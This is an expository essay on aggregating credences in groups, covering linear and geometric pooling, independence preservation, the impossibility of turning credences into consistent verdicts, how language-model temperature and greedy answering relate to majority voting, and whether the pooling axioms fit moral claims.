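Ruth and Sam are wondering whether to report a friend's tax fraud. Both have credence 0.5 that reporting it is obligatory. Ruth thinks that if reporting it isn't obligatory, it is probably permitted, whereas Sam thinks that in that case it is probably wrong.

| | Obligatory | Merely permitted | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
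| Sam | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Geometric average | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| After rescaling | 0.556 | 0.222 | 0.222 |

The geometric averages sum to 0.9, so the group divides each by 0.9, and its credence in "obligatory" rises to 0.556. If Ruth and Sam instead pool their credences on the yes-or-no question of whether reporting is obligatory, they get 0.5.

So the group's credence in "obligatory" depends on its members' credences in the other two claims, and event-wise independence fails. If Sam agreed with Ruth about those claims, the group's credence in "obligatory" would be 0.5. If they disagreed more sharply, with credences of 0.49 and 0.01 in place of 0.4 and 0.1, it would be 0.78, even though each of them would still have credence 0.5 in "obligatory".

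This makes some sense, because geometric pooling favors worlds that nobody finds unlikely, and each of the alternatives looks unlikely to somebody. But Ruth and Sam might reasonably complain that they agreed exactly on the question at hand, and the group's answer differs from theirs.

### The order of learning under linear pooling

Linear pooling has no such problem, but it does badly when the group learns something. Let A be "Fish can be wronged" and B be "White lies are wrong". Ruth has credence 0.9 in both claims and Sam has credence 0.1 in both. Both treat the claims as independent, so Ruth's credence that both are true is 0.81 and Sam's is 0.01.

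With equal weights, the linear pool gives A and B a probability of 0.5 each and gives both together 0.41. The group's credence in B given A is therefore 0.41 ÷ 0.5, or 0.82.

Suppose an argument now convinces Ruth and Sam that fish can be wronged. Neither thinks this bears on white lies, so Ruth's credence in B stays at 0.9 and Sam's stays at 0.1. The group's credence that white lies are wrong is therefore 0.5 if it pools after hearing the argument, but 0.82 if it pools before.

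The gap arises because updating the pool shifts weight towards the person who expected the evidence. Elkin and Pettigrew give the formula, which is due to Howard Raiffa (1968):

new weight = old weight × the person's credence in the evidence ÷ the group's credence in the evidence

Ruth's weight rises from 0.5 to 0.5 × 0.9 ÷ 0.5 = 0.9, and Sam's falls to 0.1. The group's credence in B is then 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. If Ruth and Sam instead update separately and then pool with equal weights, they get 0.5.

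Elkin and Pettigrew think that the shift in weight may be right. In their example, Daniel and Fang are equally expert judges of horses. Daniel was confident that a horse called Sugar had won yesterday's race, and Fang doubted it. The newspaper then reports that Sugar won. Daniel now has the better record, so a group forming a view about today's race should arguably trust him more. If so, external Bayesianity with fixed weights is the wrong requirement.

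But no function of people's current credences can make this adjustment. After the argument about fish, Ruth and Sam are both certain of A, so we can't tell from their current credences who had expected it. Two groups could have identical credences now but need different weights because their past credences differed. The group would have to keep a record of past credences, or pool once and update only the pool from then on.

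Elkin and Pettigrew report a theorem by Madansky about when linear pooling gives two people the same result whether they pool before or after updating on the evidence. The results match only if one person has all the weight, the two agree on how likely the evidence was, or they agree on how likely the conclusion is given the evidence. A linear rule that gives matching results for every combination of opinions must therefore be a dictatorship, in which one person has all the weight.

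This, combined with the theorem that singles out linear pooling, gives an impossibility result. With at least three worlds, only a dictatorship has all three of event-wise independence, unanimity preservation and external Bayesianity.

If a group tries to avoid the conflict by pooling conditional credences directly, the result depends on which claim it starts with, as Pennock and Wellman (2013) show in *Graphical Representations of Consensus Belief*. In their example, one person has credence 0.2 in claim A, and credence in claim B of 0.4 if A is true and 0.6 if A is false. For another person, these numbers are 0.8, 0.8 and 0.3. Averaging their credences in A, and in B given A, gives the group credence 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 that both claims are true. Averaging their credences in B, and in A given B, gives 0.33. Pennock and Wellman prove that every rule that pools conditional credences separately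 has this problem, unless it violates unanimity preservation or is a dictatorship.

### Claims that nobody connects

Ruth and Sam's linear pool is another case in which independence is lost. For two people, there is a simple formula for the size of the error. If both regard A and B as independent, the pool's credence in "A and B" exceeds the product of its credences in A and B by

w₁ × w₂ × (difference in their credences in A) × (difference in their credences in B)

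where both differences are taken in the same direction. Here that is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.16, which is the gap between 0.41 and 0.25. The formula is zero only if one person has no weight or if the two agree about A or about B. Elkin and Pettigrew state the same conditions as a theorem, which they trace to Robert Laddaga (1977) and to Lehrer and Wagner (1983), in *Probability amalgamation and the independence issue*.

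Non-dictatorial linear pooling can't preserve independence in general, and an example with four worlds is enough to show this. Four is the smallest number of worlds in which two claims can be independent without anyone being certain of either. In 1984, Carl Wagner extended the result from linear rules to event-wise independent rules, apart from degenerate ones such as dictatorships.

Geometric pooling does better in this example. The four worlds are "both claims true", "only A", "only B" and "neither". Ruth gives them 0.81, 0.09, 0.09 and 0.01, and Sam gives them the same numbers in reverse order. The geometric average is 0.09 for every world, which rescales to 0.25. The claims stay independent, and the group's credence in B stays at 0.5 when it learns that A is true, whether it pools before or after learning this.

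Geometric pooling preserves independence whenever everyone being pooled regards A and B as independent. Each person's probability for each of the four worlds is then the probability of A or its negation times the probability of B or its negation. Raising these products to powers, multiplying them together and rescaling gives another product of the same form. Koliander and colleagues call this factorization preservation.

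### Why five worlds are different

Dietrich and List nevertheless include geometric pooling among the rules that fail to preserve independence. The general result comes from Genest and Wagner (1987), in *Further evidence against independence preservation in expert judgement synthesis*. As Pennock and Wellman state it, when there are at least five worlds, no pooling rule meets all of these conditions:

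- Before rescaling, the group's probability for each world depends only on the members' probabilities for that world, and in the same way for every world.
- No member is a dictator.
- If all members regard two claims as independent, so does the group, even if the claims are complicated combinations of others.

The condition on worlds is much weaker than event-wise independence. Linear and geometric pooling satisfy the weaker condition, and so does multiplicative pooling with equal calibrating probabilities.

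With only four worlds, geometric pooling meets all three conditions as long as nobody gives a world probability zero. Any two independent claims must then divide the worlds into the two-by-two pattern above, with one world in each cell. With a fifth world, at least one cell may contain two worlds, and Ruth and Sam can disagree about how to divide the cell's probability between those worlds.

We can extend the earlier example of fish and white lies by asking whether it is worse to wrong a fish than to tell a white lie. This question arises only if both claims are true. Both are true in worlds 1 and 5, and wronging a fish is worse in world 1 but not in world 5. Only the claim about fish is true in world 2, only the claim about lies is true in world 3, and neither is true in world 4.

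| | World 1 | World 2 | World 3 | World 4 | World 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Sam | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Geometric average | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| After rescaling | 0.105 | 0.263 | 0.263 | 0.263 | 0.105 |

Ruth and Sam each have credence 0.5 in "Fish can be wronged", 0.5 in "White lies are wrong" and 0.25 in both, so each treats the two claims as independent. But they disagree about more specific possibilities, and pooling their credences in those geometrically makes the claims dependent. The pool gives each claim a credence of 0.474 and both together 0.211, while independence would require 0.224. The group's credence that white lies are wrong is 0.444 if fish can be wronged and 0.5 if they can't.

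The cause is the same as in the tax fraud case. Ruth and Sam disagree only about which wrong is worse, but that disagreement lowers the geometric averages for the two worlds in which the question arises. Rescaling then moves probability to the other three worlds and breaks the two-by-two pattern. The linear pool gives 0.125, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.125, which keeps the claims independent because Ruth and Sam agree about each of them.

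A group that cares about this independence can protect it by merging worlds 1 and 5, pooling geometrically over the resulting four cells, and then using pooled credences about which wrong is worse to divide the merged cell. *Peer Disagreement and Independence Preservation* (Wagner 2011) reaches a similar general conclusion, that a group of equally weighted peers can rarely preserve every independence but can preserve independence among a fixed, finite family of partitions, which are ways of dividing up the worlds.

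However, pooling in two stages is no longer externally Bayesian. Suppose Ruth and Sam learn that world 5 is not the actual one. The group's probability for world 1 is then 0.143 if they pool before updating and 0.118 if they update before pooling.

Pennock and Wellman show that the impossibility remains even if a rule must preserve independence only among the basic claims, and not among more complicated ones. With three or more basic claims, any rule that does this and also satisfies unanimity preservation and the condition on worlds is dictatorial. Without unanimity preservation, a rule could ignore the members' opinions and always treat all worlds as equally likely, which would make all the basic claims independent.

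They trace the difficulty to cases in which two unrelated claims both bear on a third. Suppose Ruth and Sam each have credence 0.5 in "Fish feel pain" and 0.5 in "Angling makes people callous", and treat the two claims as independent. Given that at least one is true, both have credence 0.9 that angling for sport is wrong. Given that both are false, Ruth's credence is still 0.9, but Sam's is 0.1. The geometric pool then assigns "Fish feel pain" a probability of 0.5 given that angling makes people callous, and 0.625 given that it doesn't. Pooling has made the two factual claims dependent, although Ruth and Sam both treated them as independent and disagreed only about the ethics of angling.

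Geometric pooling does preserve one kind of independence, however many basic claims there are. Suppose that, once members know which of the other basic claims are true, learning whether A is true wouldn't change any member's probability for B. Then the same holds for the group's probabilities. In the angling case, Sam doesn't meet this condition. If he already knew that angling was wrong, learning that it makes people callous would give him less reason to believe that fish feel pain, since callousness could explain the wrongness by itself.

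### Does independence have to survive?

Elkin and Pettigrew regard the loss of independence as more serious than the loss of external Bayesianity. They cite Henry Kyburg and Michael Pittarelli (1996), who argue that a group that violates independence preservation will accept a set of bets that is certain to lose it money.

The pooled credences are coherent, and no set of bets that are all fair by a single coherent set of credences can lose in every world. So the loss can't come from the pooled credences alone, and the group must also be acting on something else.

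The group might still act on its members' shared judgment that the claims are unrelated. With the linear pool for fish and white lies, it would pay $41 for a bet that returns $100 if both claims are true. If it also multiplied its 0.5 credences in the two claims, as the members' judgment suggests, it would sell the same bet for $25. It would then lose $16 whether or not the claims are true. But this shows only that the group can't use both the pooled credences and the independence judgment. Someone who thinks the judgment needn't survive pooling will tell the group to drop it.

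A more troubling loss arises over time. Suppose the group pools linearly with equal weights, and pools again whenever its members learn something. It starts by making two bets that its credences count as fair:

- It pays $82 for a bet that returns $100 if white lies are wrong. If fish turn out not to be capable of being wronged, the bet is off and the group gets its $82 back.
- It pays $16 for a bet that returns $32 if fish can be wronged.

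If the group learns that fish can't be wronged, it gets a refund on the larger bet and loses the $16. If it learns that they can, Ruth and Sam pool again and arrive at 0.5, so the group will sell for $50 a bet on white lies that pays $100. Its two bets on white lies then cancel out, leaving a loss of $32. It makes $16 on the fish bet, so it loses $16 overall, the same amount as in the first case.

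The earlier excuse doesn't apply here, because each bet was fair by the group's credences at the time. But the bets exploit the failure of linear pooling with fixed weights to be externally Bayesian, and the group can avoid the loss by updating the pool instead of pooling again. The bets don't work against a geometric pool, even in the five-world case where it fails to preserve independence. The threat of a sure loss is therefore a good reason to avoid pooling repeatedly with fixed linear weights, but a weak reason to preserve every independence.

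Dietrich and List also question whether independence is always worth preserving. Two claims can be independent for a person by coincidence, even if she has no insight into how they are connected. In the five-world example, Ruth's credences of 0.20 and 0.05 happen to add up to exactly 0.25. If the 0.20 had been 0.21, with a small reduction elsewhere, the claims would no longer have been independent for her, even if she had no new thoughts about fish or lies. Dietrich and List think it more plausible to require a group to preserve only the independence that reflects causal structure, an idea they develop with Richard Bradley in another 2014 paper.

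This reply works well against the general theorem, which requires a pool to preserve every independence, including coincidental ones among complicated claims, but it does less to defend linear pooling. In the example with credences of 0.9 and 0.1, Ruth and Sam may both have thought carefully about fish and white lies and concluded that neither has any bearing on the other. The linear pool links the two anyway, merely because Ruth is more inclined than Sam to think things wrong. An outsider who can't tell which of them is the better judge might still want the link, since evidence that Ruth was right about fish is some reason to trust her about lies. But the link is an error for Ruth and Sam themselves, who want a summary of what they think about ethics.

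### Rules and properties

The table assumes fixed weights, at least two members with positive weight in every column except the last, and equal calibrating probabilities for multiplicative pooling. It also assumes at least five worlds, except in the row for two claims whose four combinations are the only worlds.

Dictatorship does best in this table and in a larger one by Koliander and colleagues, where it satisfies ten of twelve conditions. They take this as a warning that a rule can have many of the listed properties and still be of little use.

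| Property | Linear | Geometric | Multiplicative | Dictatorship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event-wise independence | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Consensus preservation | Yes | Yes, where defined | Yes, where defined | Yes |
| Unanimity preservation | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| External Bayesianity | No | Yes | Only for evidence that makes people certain of a claim | Yes |
| Individualwise Bayesianity | No | No | Yes | No |
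| Independence preservation for two claims with four worlds | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Independence preservation for all claims | No | No | No | Yes |

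## From pooled credences to yes-or-no verdicts

Groups often need verdicts as well as credences. A fisheries board can have a credence of 0.4 that angling for sport is wrong, but its members must vote yes or no on a proposed ban. Linear pooling gives coherent credences on every agenda, but a group that turns them into verdicts one claim at a time can contradict itself.

Suppose the board has three members, each certain of their own answers in the table. Nora agrees with Peter Singer. Omar takes the animal welfare position. Lena thinks fish can't be wronged, but that angling would be wrong if they could be.

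| | Fish can be wronged | If fish can be wronged, angling for sport is wrong | Angling for sport is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nora | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Omar | Yes | No | No |
| Lena | No | Yes | No |
| Linear pool | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The pooled credences are coherent, since coherence requires a credence of at least 2/3 + 2/3 − 1 = 1/3 in the conclusion, and the pooled credence is exactly 1/3. But if the board accepts every claim with a credence above one half and rejects the others, it accepts the premise and the conditional and rejects the conclusion, which is the only combination that logic excludes and one that no board member believes.

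Because each member is certain, the pooled credence in a claim is the share of members who accept it. The board is therefore taking a majority vote on each claim. In *Aggregating Probabilistic Judgments*, Ivanovska and Slavkovik (2019) show the same pattern of votes among three government ministers who disagree about carbon dioxide emissions.

### A lottery with three tickets

The three claims "Fish can be wronged", the conditional, and "Angling for sport is not wrong" can't all be true, and each board member rejects exactly one of them. The board is like someone who holds all three tickets in a lottery with one winner. Their credence that any particular ticket will lose is 2/3, but if they accept that each ticket will lose, they have accepted that no ticket will win.

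Henry Kyburg described this lottery paradox in 1961. With a million tickets, the credence that a given ticket will lose is 0.999999, high enough that almost anyone would accept that it will lose. Yet the same person is certain that some ticket will win.

In *From degrees of belief to binary beliefs*, Dietrich and List (2018) explain why turning credences into verdicts resembles combining votes. If every voter is consistent and has a view on every claim, the shares of voters who accept each claim obey the probability axioms, and each voter corresponds to a possible world. Igor Douven and Jan-Willem Romeijn had already used this likeness in 2007 to derive impossibility results about voting from results about the lottery paradox. Dietrich and List instead used theorems about voting to find out which ways of turning credences into verdicts can work.

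### The impossibility theorem

Their main theorem concerns rules that meet four conditions:

- The rule works for every coherent set of credences.
- The verdict on each claim depends only on the credence in that claim.
- If every credence is 0 or 1, the verdicts agree with the credences.
- The verdicts are consistent and complete, so that the rule accepts exactly one of each claim and its negation.

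On many agendas, no such rule can exist, even if it doesn't need a threshold and can treat different claims differently. We can prove this for a small agenda with the claims "Angling is wrong", "Hunting is wrong" and "Angling is wrong if and only if hunting is wrong".

Suppose that a credence of x is enough for accepting that angling is wrong. Suppose also that a woman has this credence and is certain that angling is wrong if and only if hunting is. Her credence that hunting is wrong must also be x. She accepts that angling is wrong and that hunting is wrong if angling is, so she must accept that hunting is wrong. Since whether someone accepts that hunting is wrong depends only on their credence in it, x is enough for anyone to accept it.

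If a man is certain that exactly one of the two is wrong, and has credence x that it is hunting, then his credence that angling is not wrong is also x. He accepts that hunting is wrong, so he must accept that angling is not. Any credence that is enough for "Angling is wrong" is therefore enough for "Angling is not wrong", and the same argument works in reverse. Someone with a credence of 0.5 in each must accept both, which is inconsistent, or neither, which is incomplete.

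Each step in this proof uses a conditional entailment. Dietrich and List call an agenda blocked if a chain of conditional entailments leads from some claim to its negation and another chain leads back. No rule meets the four conditions on a blocked agenda, but every finite agenda that is not blocked has a rule that does. Agendas for ranking three or more wrongs are blocked, and so are the full agendas of the classic pooling theorem if there are more than two worlds.

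### Suspending judgment

Demanding a verdict on everything seems unreasonable, since someone with a credence of 0.5 in a claim could accept neither it nor its negation. Dietrich and List therefore weaken the last condition and ask only that the verdicts be consistent and closed under implication, which means that anyone who accepts some claims also accepts every claim on the agenda that follows from them.

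This hardly helps. On the agenda about angling and hunting, arguments like those above show that if a credence is high enough for accepting one of the six claims, it is high enough for accepting any of them. Suppose that 0.9 is enough. Someone can have credence 0.9 that angling is wrong, 0.9 that hunting is wrong and only 0.8 that either both are wrong or neither is. Accepting the first two claims commits her to accepting the third, so 0.8 must be enough too. By the same reasoning, so must 0.6, and then 0.2. But anyone with credence 0.8 in a claim has credence 0.2 in its negation, and would have to accept both. Starting closer to 1 takes more steps but leads to the same contradiction, so the only possible rule is to accept a claim when its credence is exactly 1. A linear pool reaches 1 only if everyone with positive weight is certain of the claim.

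The problem remains even if credences only limit which sets of verdicts are reasonable, so that two people with the same credences could reasonably reach different verdicts. Dietrich and List (2019), in *The relation between degrees of belief and binary beliefs*, find that if all reasonable sets of verdicts are consistent and closed, and whether people must accept a claim depends only on their credence in it, then nobody has to accept a claim unless they are certain of it. This result and the one about suspending judgment hold exactly when the agenda is negation-connected, meaning that a chain of conditional entailments leads from every claim to its negation.

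### Going straight from many people's credences to verdicts

A group could also base its verdicts directly on its members' individual credences, without pooling them first. These contain more information than their averages. Wang and Kim (2023) show in *Aggregating Credences into Beliefs* that this doesn't remove the difficulty either. Under every rule in the table, the group judges each claim separately and respects certainty.

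| Verdicts based on | Requirement on the verdicts | Agenda | Rules that remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| One set of credences | Consistent and complete | Blocked | None |
| One set of credences | Consistent and closed | Negation-connected | Accept only what is certain |
| Many people's credences | Consistent and complete | Blocked | None |
| Many people's credences | Closed, with all members treated alike | Negation-connected | Accept only what everyone is certain of |
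| Many people's credences | Closed | Path-connected and even-negatable | Accept only what everyone in some fixed subgroup is certain of |

An agenda is even-negatable if it contains a set of claims that together are contradictory, but dropping any one of them removes the contradiction, and so does negating some even number of them. The last row assumes at least three people. If verdicts must be complete, not even a dictatorship works, because an unsure dictator has credences rather than verdicts, and turning those into verdicts raises the original problem.

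None of these agenda conditions covers the angling agenda, because no chain leads away from its conclusion. A rule for that agenda can therefore meet all four of the original conditions. For example, the board could accept the premise and the conditional only at credences above 0.75, accept the conclusion above 0.5, and accept the negation of any claim it doesn't accept. If it accepts both the premise and the conditional, coherence requires its credence in the conclusion to be above 0.75 + 0.75 − 1 = 0.5, so it accepts the conclusion too. But a board with credence 0.7 that fish can be wronged would have to declare that they can't be.

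The exception also depends on applying different rules to different claims. Wang and Kim show that if every claim must get the same rule and the verdicts must be closed, the only option on any non-simple agenda is again to accept only certainties. The angling agenda is non-simple, so this result applies to it.

### Ways out

Nora, Omar and Lena have equal weight, which produces ties under several of the proposed solutions. Suppose instead that 40 percent of a larger group share Nora's views, 35 percent share Omar's and 25 percent share Lena's. The pooled credences are 0.75 in the premise, 0.65 in the conditional and 0.4 in the conclusion.

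| Method | Premise | Conditional | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept claims above 1/2 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Accept claims above 2/3 | Yes | No verdict | No verdict |
| Settle the premise and conditional first | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Settle the conclusion first, then the premise | Yes | No | No |
| Most probable consistent set | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Nearest consistent set | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Leitgeb's stability rule | Yes | No verdict | No verdict |

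A higher threshold is the simplest remedy. Let k be the size of the largest set of claims on the agenda that is inconsistent but would become consistent if we dropped any one of them. Dietrich and List show that accepting only claims with credences above (k − 1)/k never leads to an inconsistency. Any k accepted claims each have less than a 1/k chance of being false, so the chance that at least one is false is less than 1, and all of them could be true together.

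On the angling agenda k is 3, so the threshold is 2/3. In the million-ticket lottery k is 1,000,001, counting one claim for each ticket that it will lose and one claim that some ticket will win, so the threshold is just above 0.999999. The threshold rises with the complexity of the agenda. A group that kept a fixed threshold of 0.9 would still avoid contradictions among ten or fewer claims, and Dietrich and List consider contradictions less blatant the more claims they involve.

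However, high thresholds don't make verdicts closed under implication. If the group has credence 0.7 in a premise, 0.7 in a conditional and 0.4 in the conclusion that follows from them, it would accept the premise and the conditional but not the conclusion.

The group could instead vote on the premise and the conditional, find that both pass, and infer that angling is wrong, even though 60 percent of its members are certain that it isn't. In the worst case, such a procedure can make a group accept a claim in which it has zero credence. If the group votes on the conclusion first, it decides that angling is not wrong, and if it then accepts the premise, it must reject the conditional. Whoever sets the order of the votes can therefore decide whether the group concludes that angling is wrong.

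Choosing the most probable complete and consistent set avoids this dependence on order. Here that set is Nora's, with 40 percent. But adding an unrelated claim to the agenda can change the choice. Suppose Nora's camp is evenly split over whether white lies are wrong, while Omar's camp and Lena's camp each agree among themselves. Nora's 40 percent is now divided between two sets with 20 percent each, so the most probable set is Omar's, with 35 percent, and the verdict on angling switches from "wrong" to "not wrong".

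The nearest consistent set is the one whose yes-or-no answers, counted as 1 and 0, differ least in total from the credences. On the angling agenda, the group reaches it by taking the inconsistent majority verdicts and reversing the one whose credence is closest to one half. That is the verdict on the conclusion, which has a credence of 0.4.

The philosopher Hannes Leitgeb lets the threshold depend on the credences. A claim is stable if its credence would stay above one half after the group learned any information compatible with it. "Fish can be wronged" is stable because its credence would fall only from 0.75 to 0.58 if the group learned that Nora's combination of views was mistaken. The conditional is unstable because its credence would drop to 0.42. The group then accepts claims with a credence of at least 0.75, and these verdicts are consistent and closed. The original board of three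 would accept only claims it was certain of, because its credence in the premise would drop to exactly one half.

All these methods except fixed thresholds let the verdict on one claim depend on the credences in others. Dietrich and List think this is the most promising way to avoid the impossibility result, since some claims bear on others. But someone has to decide which claims are relevant to which, and the examples show that this decision can determine the verdict.

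### Temperature and greedy answering

A language model also turns probabilities into answers, and the temperature controls how it does so. For a yes-or-no question, sampling at temperature T raises the odds to the power 1/T:

odds of "yes" at temperature T = (odds of "yes" at temperature 1)^(1/T)

If "yes" has a probability of 0.6 at temperature 1, its odds are 1.5. At a temperature of 0.5 they become 1.5² = 2.25, a probability of 0.69. At 0.25 the probability is 0.84, and at 0.1 it is 0.98. As the temperature approaches zero, the model almost always gives the more probable answer. Always choosing the most probable token is called greedy answering.

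The formula also works in reverse, so researchers can recover the original probability from repeated samples. If 80 of 100 one-word answers at a temperature of 0.5 are "yes", the odds are 4, and raising them to the power 0.5 gives the original odds of 2, or a probability of 2/3. With greedy answering, all 100 answers would be the same, so researchers couldn't work out the original probability.

Lowering the temperature can make coherent probabilities incoherent well before it reaches zero. Suppose a model exactly reproduces the fisheries board's pool of 2/3, 2/3 and 1/3. At a temperature of 0.5, these become 0.8, 0.8 and 0.2, although coherence would require at least 0.6 for the conclusion. A test that only checks whether a claim and its negation sum to 1 would miss this, because 0.8 and 0.2 still do. (Training on people's ratings can also sharpen the probabilities, even at a temperature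 of 1.)

The result also depends on how the question divides up the possibilities. Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 0.3 to "seriously wrong", 0.3 to "slightly wrong" and 0.4 to "not wrong". A greedy model, which picks the most probable answer, outputs "not wrong" when given these three options. If it is asked only whether the act is wrong, and its probabilities are coherent, "yes" has a probability of 0.6, so it outputs "yes".

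### Majority votes in chess and in ethics

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, connect greedy answering with voting. They consider an ideal model trained on examples that are each answered by a randomly chosen expert. The model that best predicts these answers gives each answer the average of the experts' probabilities, which is a linear pool with equal weights. At a temperature of 1, this model can't outperform the best expert, because its expected score is the average of the experts' scores. At a low temperature it can, because it picks the answer with the highest average probability and so avoids mistakes that only a few experts make.

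They tested this with models that learned chess from records of amateur games. Models trained only on games by players rated up to 1000 or up to 1300 reached a rating of around 1500 at a temperature of 0.001. A model trained on games by players rated up to 1500 did not surpass those players, probably because their moves were less varied.

Zhang and colleagues describe low-temperature sampling as a majority vote, which is exactly right for two options if each person always gives the same answer. When people are unsure, the winner can be an option that nobody prefers. Suppose two experts each give the best move a probability of 0.4 and give 0.6 to a bad move, but each favors a different bad move. The best move averages 0.4 and each bad move averages 0.3, so the best move wins although neither expert favored it. The majority can also lose when there are only two options. If three people have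 credences of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.9 that angling is wrong, their average is 0.57, so a greedy pool returns "yes" although two of the three would say "no".

In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured the benefit using facts about fictional people and places. They generated text from 100 simulated experts, each of whom knew only a fifth of the facts and had random false beliefs about the rest. A model trained on this text was right more than 80 percent of the time when it answered greedily. At a temperature of 1, it was right only about as often as a single expert. The method works because the experts agree when they are right but make different mistakes. Abreu and colleagues note that real people often share misconceptions, and a vote can't remove an error that most voters make.

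Moral disagreement often doesn't look like scattered error around a shared answer. Omar and Lena both deny that angling is wrong, but for incompatible reasons, and counting votes claim by claim discards those reasons. Greedy answering can make a model better at chess than everyone it learned from, but it can make a model less consistent than any of the board members on the angling agenda, because the majority's positions are inconsistent even though each member's are consistent.

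This contradiction arises when a user asks the three questions in separate conversations. In a single conversation, the model's later answers depend on its earlier ones. Take a greedy model that exactly reproduces the larger group, with its camps of 40, 35 and 25 percent. If the user asks about the premise first, the model answers "yes". Only Nora's and Omar's camps agree with that answer, and Nora's is larger, so the model then answers "yes" to the conditional and the conclusion. If the user starts with the conclusion, the model answers "no", which rules out Nora's camp. Omar's camp is larger than Lena's, so the model then answers "yes" to the premise and "no" to the conditional. Each conversation is consistent, but the model gives opposite answers about whether angling is wrong.

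## Whether the pooling axioms are right for moral claims

The pooling theorems apply to any claims that are true in some possible worlds and false in others, so they apply to "Angling for sport is wrong" just as they do to "It will rain tomorrow". But most arguments for the axioms were written with climate panels and weather forecasts in mind, and some rely on assumptions about facts and evidence that may not hold in ethics.

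### What a moral credence measures

Moral realists think there are moral facts, so for them a credence of 0.4 that angling is wrong is a degree of belief about how things are, like a credence of 0.4 that it will rain. Expressivists think moral judgments express attitudes closer to desires than to beliefs. On their view, people who call angling wrong are expressing disapproval of it, and it is less clear what 0.4 would measure.

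In 2002, the philosopher Michael Smith raised a problem for the obvious candidate, the strength of the disapproval. *Non-Cognitivism and the Dimensions of Evaluative Judgement* (Lenman, 2003) summarizes his point that evaluative judgments vary in how confident people are, how stable that confidence is when they learn more, and how important they take the matter to be. *Metaethical Implications* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord) gives an example in which confidence and importance differ. Someone might doubt that they have a strong reason to save a stranger's two children at the cost of their own child, but be confident that they have a weak reason to satisfy their whims. Degrees of belief can capture this because they can vary independently of importance, whereas the strength of a desire is only one number and can't measure both.

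Expressivists have replied in several ways. *Attitudinal ambivalence* proposes that moral doubt is the degree to which someone has conflicting attitudes towards the same thing. Beddor, in *Fallibility for Expressivists*, interprets remarks such as "I believe that lying is wrong, but I might be mistaken" as expressions of moral uncertainty, and looks for an expressivist account of that uncertainty. Sepielli (2012), in *Normative uncertainty for non-cognitivists*, argues that any version of expressivism that might explain how moral judgments can be probabilistically consistent can also answer Smith. But according to the abstract of *Quasi-realism and normative certitude*, critics have found all the earlier attempts inadequate.

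This dispute matters for pooling because the theorems assume coherent inputs. An ambivalent person might disapprove of angling to degree 0.7 and approve of it to degree 0.6, which sum to 1.3. If everyone in a group is like this, the average of their numbers will be incoherent too.

Dietrich and List face the same issue with rankings. Their alternative to degrees of belief, which needs no correct ranking, is to read the numbers as vague preferences, meaning how far someone leans towards each comparison. But a person's leanings must still fit a coherent set of probabilities for complete rankings. Suppose a woman leans to degree 0.7 towards each of these claims:

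- Lying is worse than stealing.
- Stealing is worse than promise-breaking.
- Promise-breaking is worse than lying.

Her numbers sum to 2.1, but at most two of these claims can be true in any ranking, so coherent numbers can't sum to more than 2. Dietrich and List point out that standard theories of vague preference allow such numbers and tend to lead to impossibility results like Arrow's. Someone who rejects moral facts can still use the pooling theorems, but needs another reason why attitudes should obey the probability axioms.

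### Fair representation and truth

Dietrich and List distinguish two ways to justify a group's credences. A procedural justification appeals to fairness to the members, and an epistemic justification appeals to how well the credences reflect the evidence or track the truth. These can conflict when some members are better judges than others, because giving them more weight helps track the truth, but fairness may require equal weights. Dietrich and List conclude that linear pooling has a procedural justification but no epistemic one, even if better judges get more weight, because averaging doesn't properly combine the information behind people's opinions.

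Elkin and Pettigrew offer epistemic arguments on the other side. One measures the error of a credence by its squared distance from 1 if the claim is true and from 0 if it is false. Suppose two people have credences of 0.9 and 0.3 that angling is wrong, so that their equal-weight linear pool is 0.6. If angling is wrong, their errors average 0.25 and the pool's error is 0.16. If it isn't wrong, their errors average 0.45 and the pool's error is 0.36. Either way, the pool's error is 0.09 lower than the expected error of a member chosen at random. Elkin and Pettigrew also report a theorem that if a group's credences are not a linear pool of its members' credences, there are other credences that every member expects to be more accurate. Both results assume that moral claims are true or false, though nobody needs to know which are true.

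Doing better than a randomly chosen member is a low standard, though, and linear pooling is a poor way to learn from experts. Imagine a newcomer to ethics who would adopt either of two experts' credences after hearing it alone, and the average after hearing both. If the newcomer is coherent, they must already be certain that the experts agree. Suppose the highest credence either expert might report is 0.9, and the first expert reports it. The newcomer moves to 0.9, and coherence requires them to expect their credence to average 0.9 after they hear the second expert too. They must therefore expect the second expert's report to average 0.9. Since that report can't be higher than 0.9, they must be certain it will be exactly 0.9. The same reasoning works with the experts swapped, then for the next highest credence, and so on.

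Fairness doesn't clearly favor linear pooling either. Elkin and Pettigrew suggest that members of a group could reasonably complain if the group's credences were further from their own than necessary. The credences with the smallest total distance from the members' are the linear pool with equal weights if we measure distance by squared differences, but the geometric pool if we use the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The procedural case for linear pooling therefore relies mainly on event-wise independence.

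### One claim at a time

Dietrich and List's democratic argument for event-wise independence is that a group's view on an issue should depend only on its members' views on that issue. To find out what a town thinks about angling, we should ask people about angling and ignore what they think about white lies.

Event-wise independence also prevents agenda manipulation. Under geometric pooling, a chair could raise Ruth and Sam's collective credence that they must report the tax fraud from 0.5 to 0.556 just by distinguishing "merely permitted" from "wrong". Drawing this distinction wouldn't change their collective credence under linear pooling.

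Dietrich and List find event-wise independence implausible for compound claims such as "snow or wind", because a group should be able to use its members' credences in snow and in wind. "Angling for sport is wrong" isn't a compound of that kind, but people usually have reasons for such a verdict, and a group that ignores those reasons may reach a verdict it can't defend.

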